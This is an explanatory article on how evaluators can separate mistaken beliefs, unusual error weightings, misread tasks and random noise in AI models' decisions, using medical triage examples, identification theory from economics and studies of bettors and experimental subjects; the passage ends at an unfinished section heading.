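# Separating mistaken beliefs from unusual preferences in AI decision evaluations

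## What an odd choice by a model can mean

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models, mostly large language models, partly by giving them decisions to make, such as whether to send a patient to a specialist, block a payment or accept a gamble. When a model chooses badly, the evaluator has to work out why before anyone can fix it. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, helps by separating how likely a decision-maker thinks each outcome is from how much it cares about each. A model can go wrong in either. It can also misunderstand the question or answer partly at random.

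Suppose a hospital uses a model for triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. The prompt sets a penalty of 1 for a needless referral to a specialist, 4 for a missed case and 0 for a correct decision. Given everything in the file, one patient has an 8% chance of having the disease. The model refers the patient. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, found that models often err in this direction, rating mild cases as more urgent than they are.

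### Why the referral looks wrong

The two numbers in the prompt are *error costs*, the losses attached to a false positive (acting when one should not, here a needless referral) and to a false negative (failing to act when one should, here a missed case). Write *p* for the chance of disease. Referring is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × 1. Not referring is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its average cost is *p* × 4. The two are equal when 1 − *p* = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 1/5. Above 20% referral is the cheaper choice, and below 20% it is the dearer one. That break-even point is the *decision threshold*, and the same algebra gives it for any pair of costs:

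threshold = false-positive cost ÷ (false-positive cost + false-negative cost)

If the patient has an 8% chance of being ill, referring has an expected loss of 0.92, nearly three times the 0.32 for not referring. The referral is a poor decision even if this patient turns out to be ill.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it as harm divided by harm plus benefit. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a missed emergency counts ten times as much as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to about one in eleven.

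Economists usually speak of *utility*, a number measuring how much a decision-maker values an outcome, and of *expected utility*, its probability-weighted average. A cost is a utility with the sign reversed, so minimizing expected cost is the same as maximizing expected utility.

### Four routes to the same referral

The table gives four explanations, with the numbers each one attributes to the model.

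| Explanation | Chance of disease | Cost of a needless referral | Cost of a missed case | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of not referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the patient | 40% | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Unusual weighting of the errors | 8% | 1 | 20 | 0.92 | 1.60 |
| "Refer" taken to mean a free note in the file | 8% | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Partly random answer | 8% | 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

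A *belief* is the probability a decision-maker assigns to something it does not know for certain. A model that puts this patient at 40% is right to refer, given that belief. The mistaken estimate may be an isolated error, or the model may have poor *calibration* in general. A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely happen. In both cases, the estimate can be improved with fuller evidence, training on cases with known outcomes, or a numerical correction to the model's probabilities.

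Suppose the evaluator instead decides that the model is overcautious and tells it to refer patients only when their chance of disease is above 50%. This patient now correctly stays at home. The next patient, whose chance of disease the model accurately judged to be 45%, also stays at home, with an expected loss of 1.80 compared with 0.55 for a referral. Moving the threshold is sometimes a reasonable patch. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were poorly calibrated, and suggest choosing a threshold from cases that local doctors have reviewed. This works only while the model still ranks patients sensibly and its estimates keep the same relation to real outcomes.

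A model with an unusual weighting knows that the chance is 8% but treats a missed case as 20 times as bad as a needless referral. Its threshold for referral is 1/21, about 4.8%, so it refers the patient. Because the model already has the right probability, the repair is to state the priorities more plainly or train the model to apply the costs it receives, rather than to teach it more medicine. (The hospital's figure of 4 may also need checking.) Training results support the view that accurate probabilities don't ensure good decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, only for accurate probabilities. When they asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, the probabilities had improved much more than the decisions. Rewarding only good decisions improved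 the decisions but left the probabilities nearly as bad as before.

Correcting a model's beliefs can also change the preferences inferred from its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the true probability of disease. This should have corrected only the models' beliefs, but the relative costs that best explained their choices also shifted.

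If the model thinks "refer" means leaving a note in the file, with no downside, then any chance of disease above zero justifies it. The model's medical knowledge and priorities are sound. This is a *misread task*, a false belief about what an option does or what earns a reward, rather than about the world. Test results and patient histories correct false beliefs about patients, but only clearer instructions correct a misreading of "refer". An evaluator who trains this model to refer less often is teaching it to leave fewer notes. If someone later fixes the wording, the model may carry that reluctance over to real referrals and miss people who are ill. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a similar misreading, in which a model received a preference score of 50% on a scale that also ran below zero, and treated it as neutral when it meant a moderate liking.

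The remaining possibility is *choice noise*, variation that reflects neither beliefs nor preferences. Language models normally pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In a standard formula from economics, which Yamin, Tang and colleagues also use, an option becomes less likely as its cost rises. In this case the probability of referral is 1/(1 + e^(0.60/β)), where 0.60 is the extra cost of referring and β sets the amount of noise. A model with the right belief and the right costs refers 35% of the time when β is 1 and about 5% of the time when β is 0.2. Evaluators can correct for noise by asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer, or by reducing the randomness. Adjusting the model's priorities because of one unlucky draw would shift its other decisions for no reason.

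Models differ greatly in how noisy their choices are. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared triage decisions made at similar levels of stated risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common category every time, and Grok 4 did so 66% of the time.

Real models do not always fit one row. Some have sound beliefs and preferences but fail to combine them. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) asked six small models for a probability and a decision in the same response. When the models answered without working through the problem first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in a simple maze that correctly reported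 a direction as blocked and then moved that way. Failures of this kind look like noise when they are haphazard, but if they lean in one direction they look like an unusual weighting, even though the model needs practice at the calculation.

These terms don't require a view on whether models have an inner life. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that an observer infers from some of a model's answers and uses to predict the others. A preference can be treated the same way. A *reported belief* is the probability a model states when asked. Under this definition of belief, it is one piece of evidence about the belief that drives the model's choices, and the two may differ.

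### Unequal costs and risk aversion

In economics, *risk aversion* is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff, such as taking $50 for certain over a coin flip that pays $110 or nothing. A model that gives heavy weight to missed cases may not be risk-averse in this sense, just as a person who thinks a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless referral may still take the coin flip. Sun, Min and colleagues use "risk attitude" for the whole step from perceived risk to decision, which is convenient for comparing models but doesn't separate risk aversion from a strong dislike of one kind of error.

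Risk aversion in the strict sense can also produce the referral. Suppose the model accepts the stated costs but weights each loss by its square. The cost of 1 stays at 1, the cost of 4 becomes 16, and the threshold falls to 1/17, or 5.9%. At 8% the model refers, as it would if it had multiplied the cost of a missed case by five. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can set both stated costs to 1. Squaring then changes nothing and the threshold is 50%, whereas the model that multiplies missed cases by five has a threshold of 1/6. Only the second model would refer a patient with a 30% chance of disease.

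*Probability weighting* means treating a known probability as if it were larger or smaller when choosing. A model might read "8%" in the prompt, repeat it correctly when asked, and still choose as though it were 25%. Evaluators can detect this most easily with a *given probability*, one stated in the task so that the model doesn't have to estimate it. When the probabilities are unknown, the choice may also reflect *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for gambles with known probabilities over gambles with unknown ones.

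### A real failure with three diagnoses

Researchers have already had this disagreement about a consumer product. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service on written cases with four possible answers, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". In 33 of 64 emergency responses, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also rated 83 of 128 non-urgent cases as too urgent. The paper points largely to faulty medical judgement. For example, in one asthma case the service noted a sign that the patient's breathing was failing and then explained it away.

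Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model reported to run the service, and several other models on the same cases. All of them ranked patients by urgency very well. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no rise in unnecessary referrals. This points to the weighting of errors as part of the explanation, but not all of it, since the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates should have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals.

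A third group blames the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the asthma case 25 times per model. Three of the five models recommended emergency care at most 6 of 25 times when they had to answer with a single letter, but all 25 times when they could write freely. On the four original emergency cases, however, the models under-triaged more often in free text (50%) than in the original format (17%). All the free-text answers counted as under-triage advised same-day care, which is below emergency care on the four-point scale.

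The weighting explanation has the most direct support, because changing the stated seriousness of the errors changed the behaviour. However, the evidence comes from a substitute, because the version of the service that failed is no longer available to test. The diagnosis matters because one calls for better medical training, another for explicit priorities in the prompt and the third for a different exam. An untargeted fix can also reduce one error while increasing the other. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), another triage test, a change of prompt cut Claude Haiku 4.5's over-triage from 41.5% to 22.2% but raised its under-triage from 5.2% to 14.8%. If both rates are shares of the same cases, a hospital that considers under-triage four times as bad as over-triage is worse off with the new prompt.

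### The order of the diagnosis

It is best to check first that the model understands the options, because a misread option spoils every later measurement. The evaluator can then offer choices with given probabilities, which show the model's attitude to risk without asking it to estimate anything. Repeating and rewording these choices separates a steady preference from noise. Next, the evaluator can ask for the model's own probabilities and test whether its actions follow them, which is necessary because choices alone cannot reveal the cause of an odd decision. If the penalties for errors were stated, the evaluator can then work out how much of the loss from a bad decision came from the model's beliefs and how much from the way it weighed those penalties. If they were not stated, the evaluator can infer the penalties that the choices imply. Summary scores of rationality are best left until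 last, since a single number can obscure any of these causes.

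## Why choices alone cannot reveal the cause

Collecting more choices averages out random noise, but it may never let an evaluator tell whether an AI's odd choices come from a false belief or an unusual preference. Economists treat this as a question of *identification*: whether even unlimited data of the kind available could single out one explanation.

### Two models with the same referrals

With *p* again as the chance of disease, the threshold rule for referrals can take a more revealing form:

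refer if [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [false-negative cost ÷ false-positive cost] ≥ 1

The first bracket holds the odds of disease, and the second holds how bad a missed case is relative to a needless referral. The decision depends only on their product. A model that gives the patient a 10% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 9) and treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless referral gets 1/9 × 9 = 1. A model that gives the same patient a 50% chance and treats the two errors as equally bad gets 1 × 1 = 1, so both models are exactly at the threshold for referral.

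New evidence doesn't distinguish the two models. Suppose a patient's blood test comes back positive, a result three times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. By Bayes's rule, the result triples the odds of illness, whatever they were before. One model moves from 10% to 25% and the other from 50% to 75%, but the product of the odds and the preference weight is 3 for both, so both refer the patient. As long as the two models update on evidence in the same way, they will make the same choice about this patient after any test.

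The two models still need different treatment. If 10% is the right figure and the hospital does consider a missed case nine times as bad, the 10% model has no faults, while the 50% model has two that cancel out. If a developer corrected the 50% model's medical knowledge without changing its priorities, its product would fall to 1/9, and it would start sending home patients it used to refer.

The same exchange works for any number of *states*, meaning ways the world might turn out to be. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. Replace the decision-maker's belief with any other that leaves every state possible. Then divide the utility of each outcome by the factor by which the probability of its state has risen:

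new utility in a state = old utility × (old probability ÷ new probability)

Probability times utility is then unchanged in every state, so the expected utility of every option is unchanged too. The table shows the calculation for one option, an appointment next week, using losses instead of utilities.

| Patient's condition | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model A: product | Model B: probability | Model B: loss | Model B: product |
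|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 70% | 1 | 0.7 | 35% | 2 | 0.7 |
| Mildly ill | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Seriously ill | 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 25% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Expected loss | | | 3.1 | | | 3.1 |

Model B assigns serious illness two and a half times the probability that Model A does, but only 40% of the loss. If Model B's losses for every other option offset the difference in probabilities in the same way, the two models will rank all the options alike. Their slips won't distinguish them either, because in the standard formula for noisy choice, the chance of a slip depends only on the gaps in expected loss, which are identical for both models.

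### The usual assumption and its weakness

Leonard Savage in 1954, and Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, set out the classic theories of how choices reveal beliefs. Both theories rely on *state-independent utility*, the assumption that a given prize is worth the same in every state. Under this assumption, only one belief fits the choices. The conversion in the table is ruled out because dividing by 2.5 in one state and by 0.5 in another would make the same prize worth different amounts.

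Tsakas illustrates the problem with an example adapted from letters between Savage and Aumann. A paralysed man may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery, because a 90% chance of losing $10,000 balances a 10% chance of gaining $90,000. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. The same indifference implies a 75% chance of recovery if she values it three times as much in that case, and a 50% chance if she values it nine times as much.

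Her choices can sometimes prove the assumption false. She might, for example, enjoy gambling when her husband is well and be neutral about risk when he is ill, in which case no single utility function covers both states. But choices can never prove the assumption true. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) points out that they can show that a state-independent utility would fit, but not that it is the person's real one, since all the converted versions fit equally well. Jacques Drèze raised the problem in 1961, and Peter Fishburn, Edi Karni and others later developed it. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious, adding, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing which probability to report amounts to choosing a bet.

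For the triage model, the equivalent assumption is that a penalty point matters equally whether the patient is ill or healthy. A model that learned a strong aversion to missed diagnoses from medical writing could easily violate this assumption, even if it repeats the hospital's penalties correctly.

### When the planning may be faulty too

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker combines its beliefs and preferences correctly, apart from occasional slips. Real decision-makers also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what this means for AI systems that would learn what people want by watching them. They split a person into a *reward function*, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains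 all the person's biases. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation but cannot see either part.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is one line long: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour regardless. Applied to a doctor who treats patients well, the method yields some absurd but consistent accounts:

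- The doctor wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The doctor's only wish is to do whatever the doctor in fact does, and the doctor plans perfectly.
- The doctor hates doing those same things, and always picks the most hated option.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally do, doesn't rule these out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones add almost nothing to that minimum. This measure also fails to separate a sensible account from its mirror image. Suppose the doctor wants patients to live and plans fairly well. Adding only a few symbols to the program reverses both parts, giving a doctor who wants patients to die but plans so perversely that they live.

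These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. It is only a conjecture that the account most people would call reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is irrational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time.

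That argument has a gap. A very long account can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people really do pursue goals with imperfect planning. Simplicity might then favour the reasonable account over the script-follower, but it would not rule out the mirror image. In science this would be harmless because, as the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Preferences are different because someone may act on them, and an assistant that adopted the doctor's reversed goals would try to kill the patients.

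Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share such assumptions. Another proposal is to examine an agent's internal workings, which the blog post *Learning human preferences* contrasts with knowing its inputs and outputs. A language model is far easier for developers to inspect than a brain, but someone still has to decide which internal part counts as a preference.

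Most practical methods assume a particular kind of planner, often one that usually picks the better option but makes random errors. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even under this assumption, an expert's behaviour in sequential decisions determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the current state, unless the analyst restricts the form of the reward or fixes that term by convention.

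*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allowed for a wider range of errors. Three open-weight models played games in which private gain could conflict with a partner's income or with the environment. A model might contribute little to a common fund because it gives little weight to its partner's income, does not look beyond the current round, or discounts later benefits. The researchers estimated preferences together with five departures from perfect play: noisy choices, discounting of the future, planning one round ahead, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses.

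Because these explanations can account for the same choices, the design had to supply extra information. Each game had 500 versions that differed in length, starting incomes, returns and environmental stakes, and the prompt disclosed the partner's strategy so that the models did not have to guess it. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, which suggests that they reflect more than the quirks of a single game, though all the estimates relied on the same assumptions about planning.

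### Why bettors overpay for longshots

Gambling shows how the right choices can settle a question that simpler choices leave open. Horse-racing bettors put too much money on longshots, the horses least likely to win. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used records of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked. Betting at random lost 23%, and backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5%.

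Bettors may love risk and knowingly accept a worse average return for a chance at a large prize, or they may value money in proportion to the amount but overestimate tiny chances. Both explanations fit simple bets on the winner perfectly. A winning $1 bet at 100 to 1 returns $101, including the stake, so a 61% average loss means that such a horse wins about 0.39% of the time. A bettor who knows this would have to value the $101 at about 259 times the dollar staked to find the bet worthwhile. A bettor who values the $101 at exactly 101 times the dollar would have to think the horse's chance is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Inflating either the value of the prize or the probability by a factor of about 2.6 therefore explains the bet. (These figures ignore the track's cut, which the paper corrects for.) Repeating the calculation at all odds produces a utility curve and a curve of distorted probabilities,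 either of which explains all the win bets.

The explanations differ for combination bets. An *exacta* requires the bettor to name the first two horses in order. If one horse is at 4 to 1 and another at 9 to 1, bettors treat these odds as chances of 1/5 and 1/10. If they judge an exacta in two steps, they start with the 1/5 chance that the 4-to-1 horse wins. The other horse's chance of coming second is then its share of the remaining probability, 1/10 ÷ (1 − 1/5) = 1/8. The perceived chance of the exacta is 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, or odds of 39 to 1. For the reverse order, it is 1/10 × 2/9 = 1/45, or 44 to 1. These are the average odds that Snowberg and Wolfers found in the data.

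A risk-lover would care about the final payoff. A bet at around 40 to 1 is a longshot even if neither half of it is, so risk-lovers would overpay for it as they do for a single horse at 40 to 1, and the odds would be shorter than 39 to 1. To compare the two explanations, Snowberg and Wolfers used the curves they had fitted to win bets to predict the prices of three kinds of combination bet. A *quinella* names the first two horses in either order, and a *trifecta* names the first three in order.

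| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, risk-love | Average error, misperception | Share of bets where misperception came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misperception model fits better in each comparison, narrowly for quinellas and by a wide margin for trifectas. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers estimated each horse's chance of coming second from race results instead of using the formula above. A stricter test used 60,288 races to check how well each model predicted which of the top two finishers had won, given the exacta and quinella odds. The misperception model's predictions were positively related to the actual results (a coefficient of 0.63). The risk-love model's were negatively related (−0.59), because under that model ordinary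 exacta odds implied heavy overpayment, so it underestimated the chance of whichever order had occurred.

The result is narrower than the word "misperception" suggests. Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that a bettor might know the true chances and simply prefer certain types of gamble, and their formulas cannot distinguish such a preference from a distorted probability. Their test therefore shows that the distortion applies to probabilities more than to money, but it does not prove that bettors hold false beliefs. The test also assumes that bettors judge the two horses one after the other. If they judged the combination as a whole and exaggerated its small chance, the odds would look the same as under risk-love. The errors of 28% to 57% also leave much unexplained.

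The answer does not automatically carry over to other markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Contracts bought for under 10 cents lost about 19% of the money spent on them, although averaging by event instead of by dollar gave a 4% gain. Prices were furthest from the true frequencies in the middle of the range, by up to about seven percentage points, and were within about half a point for contracts under 10 cents, whereas theories of misperception predict the largest distortions at the extremes. Accounts with a history of buying longshots lost 22% on them, and other accounts lost 20%. This small difference is also evidence against a distinct group of risk-lovers bearing the losses, but weaker evidence against a mild taste for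 longshots that most traders share.

### Four kinds of information that help

The first is *varied payoffs*, in which the evaluator raises the stated penalty for a missed case and notes when the model starts to refer. If the model accepts the stated penalties and switches when a missed case is penalised nine times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, it gives the patient a 10% chance of having the condition. But a model that puts the chance at 50% and counts missed cases at a ninth of their stated weight would switch at the same point. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) gives a similar example from hiring. An employer favours one of two groups that perform equally well, and the difference in hiring rates could reflect either a false belief about ability or a dislike of the other group. Choices from many different sets of options, combined with records of how the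 hires turned out, can separate the two, but Duraj's method also assumes state-independent utility.

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by using *given probabilities*, which are stated in the prompt. Suppose the prompt states a 10% chance of disease, so the model doesn't have to estimate it, and the model starts to refer at a ratio of 3 instead of 9. It may be giving missed cases three times their stated weight, or it may be treating 10% as if it were 25%. Repeating the test with a stated chance of 90% helps to distinguish these explanations. A model that triples the weight of missed cases would switch at a ratio of 1/27. A model that exaggerates small chances in general would overrate the 10% chance of health, so it would treat 90% as 75% and switch at 1/3.

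When the model has to estimate the probability itself, the evaluator can ask for its estimate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues used these *reported beliefs* in place of the hidden ones to infer from the models' decisions how much weight they gave to different errors. Their results barely changed when they asked in other ways or added noise to the answers. The results are therefore less likely to be an accident of wording, but every version of the analysis assumes that the reported probability is close to the one the model used to decide.

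When people have a stake in an outcome, Tsakas suggests asking them about a related question in which they have none. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so her bets on which it was should be honest. Say she would put the chance that he took the drug at 60% if he recovers and 20% if he doesn't. The overall chance is 50%, so she must put his chance of recovery at 75%, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Bayes's rule then gives a 60% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed his chance was before the trial came up.

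The last kind of information comes from *interventions on one component*, which change a belief or the stakes but not both. Tsakas uses one to check whether a Democrat has exaggerated the chance of a Democratic victory. After reporting a probability, the person picks one of two coin tosses. The first pays either both a cash prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or nothing. The second pays either the prize or the donation, but never both. Someone who values the prize more if the Democrats win will want it to coincide with the donation, and the same preference will have pushed up the reported probability. Choosing the first toss reveals an exaggeration, but not its size.

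With a language model, the evaluator can intervene more directly by stating the true probability in the prompt. Suppose the triage model refers a patient whose chance of disease is 8%. Once told this figure, a model that referred the patient because it believed the chance was 40% should stop, while one that counts a missed case as 20 times as bad as a needless referral should still refer. This test separates the two explanations only if the new information leaves the model's priorities unchanged, and in Yamin, Tang and colleagues' experiments, the priorities implied by the models' choices also changed.

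## Checking that the model understood the task

Stating the true probability or raising a penalty helps an evaluator separate mistaken beliefs from unusual preferences only if the model reads the prompt as intended. Suppose the triage model swaps the hospital's two penalties, so that it thinks a needless referral carries a penalty of 4 and a missed case a penalty of 1. It then refers patients only when their chance of disease is above 80%, instead of 20%. Its medical estimates are accurate, and it minimizes the expected penalty as it understands it. An evaluator who assumes the model understood the penalties will wrongly conclude either that it gives missed cases a sixteenth of their stated weight, if they trust its estimates, or that it mistakes an 80% chance of disease for a 20% one, if they trust its priorities. Collecting more data would make either result more precise without correcting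 the error.

### What the prompt has to state

A model cannot correctly understand a task if the instructions leave out something essential. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out what people need to know before a researcher can call their decisions biased, and the same list works for a model. The instructions must give the available actions, the possible states of the world, the score for each combination of action and state, and either the probabilities of the states or enough evidence to work them out. They are complete if a perfectly rational reader could use them to find the best action.

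Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Of these, 39 concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the task.

In one of their invented examples, participants see election forecasts and say whether they would vote for the candidate of a party assigned to them. They earn 25 cents whenever that candidate wins a simulated election. The simulation is based on the forecast, so their votes don't affect the payment. If one type of chart makes votes more sensitive to how close the race is, a researcher therefore has no grounds for calling those votes better.

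The evaluator also has to grade by the rule in the prompt. Suppose the prompt sets a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary referral and 4 for a missed case, but the evaluator counts correct diagnoses. A model that refers patients with a 30% chance of disease is following its instructions, yet it will lose marks seven times out of ten. Unclear rules cause a similar problem in tests for misconduct, where a model that guesses wrong about what is allowed can appear disobedient.

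Participants can misunderstand even a complete prompt. Hullman and colleagues list four ways to lose points on a well-specified task: starting from the wrong probabilities, missing information in the evidence, updating on it incorrectly, and choosing the wrong action for the resulting belief. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four, so any test for a particular bias also tests whether participants understood the task.

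### Six checks, in order

The evaluator can first ask the model, in a separate conversation, to explain in its own words what each option does and what penalty each result carries. This will often reveal that the model has swapped the penalties or believes "refer" means leaving a note in the file. But a model can repeat that a missed case carries a penalty of 4 without having worked out that sending an ill patient home counts as a missed case.

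Asking for the payoff of a named outcome makes copying harder. For example, what is the total penalty if the model refers one healthy patient and sends home one ill patient? The answer is 5, and a program can mark it. Because the question specifies the outcome, a correct answer doesn't show that the model can weigh uncertain outcomes.

The evaluator can then add an option that is worse than an ordinary referral whether or not the patient is ill. An ordinary referral has a penalty of 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill. A "deferred referral" has penalties of 2 and 1, so no belief about the patient and no dislike of missed cases can justify choosing it. A model that keeps choosing it has misread the penalties, is answering at random or is responding to something else, such as the cautious-sounding word "deferred". Avoiding it is weaker evidence that a model understood the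 task, because the model that swapped the penalties would have no reason to choose it either.

Economists have used the same kind of check on people. In one guessing game, two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two-thirds of the average wins. The lower number always wins, so zero is never a worse choice than any other, yet many players pick a higher number. Researchers had taken this as a sign that people cannot think strategically. *The control of game form recognition in experiments* looks for the cause in the instructions and procedures instead.

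Swapping the labels and order of the options shows whether the model is responding to what the options say. Suppose "refer" is option A in half the runs and option B in the rest. A model that always picks A will refer half the patients, which looks like indifference unless the evaluator examines the results for each version separately. If the model chooses the same action in both versions, its choice depends on what the options say, although it may misunderstand them in the same way each time.

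Rewording the task without changing the payoffs can expose some of these consistent misreadings. For example, "A missed case costs 4 and a needless referral costs 1" means the same as "a needless referral costs 1, and a missed case costs as much as four of them". If the model's choice changes, it may have misread one version, or the wording may sway it even though it understands both. Repeating the payoff questions for each version helps distinguish these explanations. The required answer format also matters, as the asthma case showed when models had to reply with a single letter.

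The last check is to remove a fact that the decision depends on, such as the penalty for a missed case. A model that had been using the penalties should point out that the information is missing, or at least state what it is assuming. If it gives the same answer without comment, it may have ignored the penalty all along or made one up.

### How models fill the gaps

Models often supply the missing fact without saying so. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B on questions about people's rankings. Some of the questions had no definite answer. The models did much worse on these than on the others, and in several settings they almost never recognised them as unanswerable.

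If someone ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst, we can't tell from the ranking whether they would rather have a and d together or b and c, because it doesn't show how much better each item is than the next. On such questions, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item. They did so even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20, and only a few responses described the rule as an assumption. Marking responses correct if they stated their assumption barely changed the gap between the two kinds of question.

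The models were answering on someone else's behalf and had filled a gap in the instructions, but an evaluator who saw only these choices might conclude that they care only about the best item. A triage model that isn't told how bad each kind of error is could also fill the gap with a default, which would look like a strong preference about errors.

Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks. In one set of questions, it helped Gemini notice missing information but led Claude to choose that answer even when the question had a solution. Without the option, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and declared two items impossible to compare, so they scored well on the unanswerable questions for the wrong reason. Evaluators should therefore use matched pairs of prompts, one complete and one with a fact missing, and credit the model only if it tells them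 apart. Developers can also train models to spot missing costs. The four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### A $2 card that seemed to be worth more

Experiments on people show that misunderstanding a task can look convincingly like a preference. Economists often measure how much someone values an object with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure. The owner names the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the owner's, the owner sells at the drawn price. Otherwise the owner keeps the object. The named price affects only whether the owner sells, not how much they receive, so the best strategy is to name what the object is worth to them.

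In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (2014), Cason and Plott tested the BDM method with a card that participants could exchange for $2, so its value was known. The method failed to recover that value. Instead, the answers had features that researchers often cite as evidence of unusual preferences or of sensitivity to how a choice is framed. Cason and Plott traced the discrepancy to some participants who apparently thought, mistakenly, that they would receive the price they named.

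This mistake looks like a preference. Suppose the random price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $6. A participant who expects to be paid the price they name should ask for $4, because they believe this gives them a one-in-three chance of $4 and otherwise leaves them with the $2 card, for an average of about $2.67. If the maximum price rises to $8, the best request under the same mistake is $5. The participant appears to value a $2 card at $4 or $5, depending on a maximum price that should be irrelevant, but is actually maximizing income under rules they have misunderstood.

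*Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated these results. But some odd choices persist even when people understand the task. One example is the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) found the effect even among participants who correctly priced an item of known value and could calculate the payoffs of their choices.

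### Gambles without the risk

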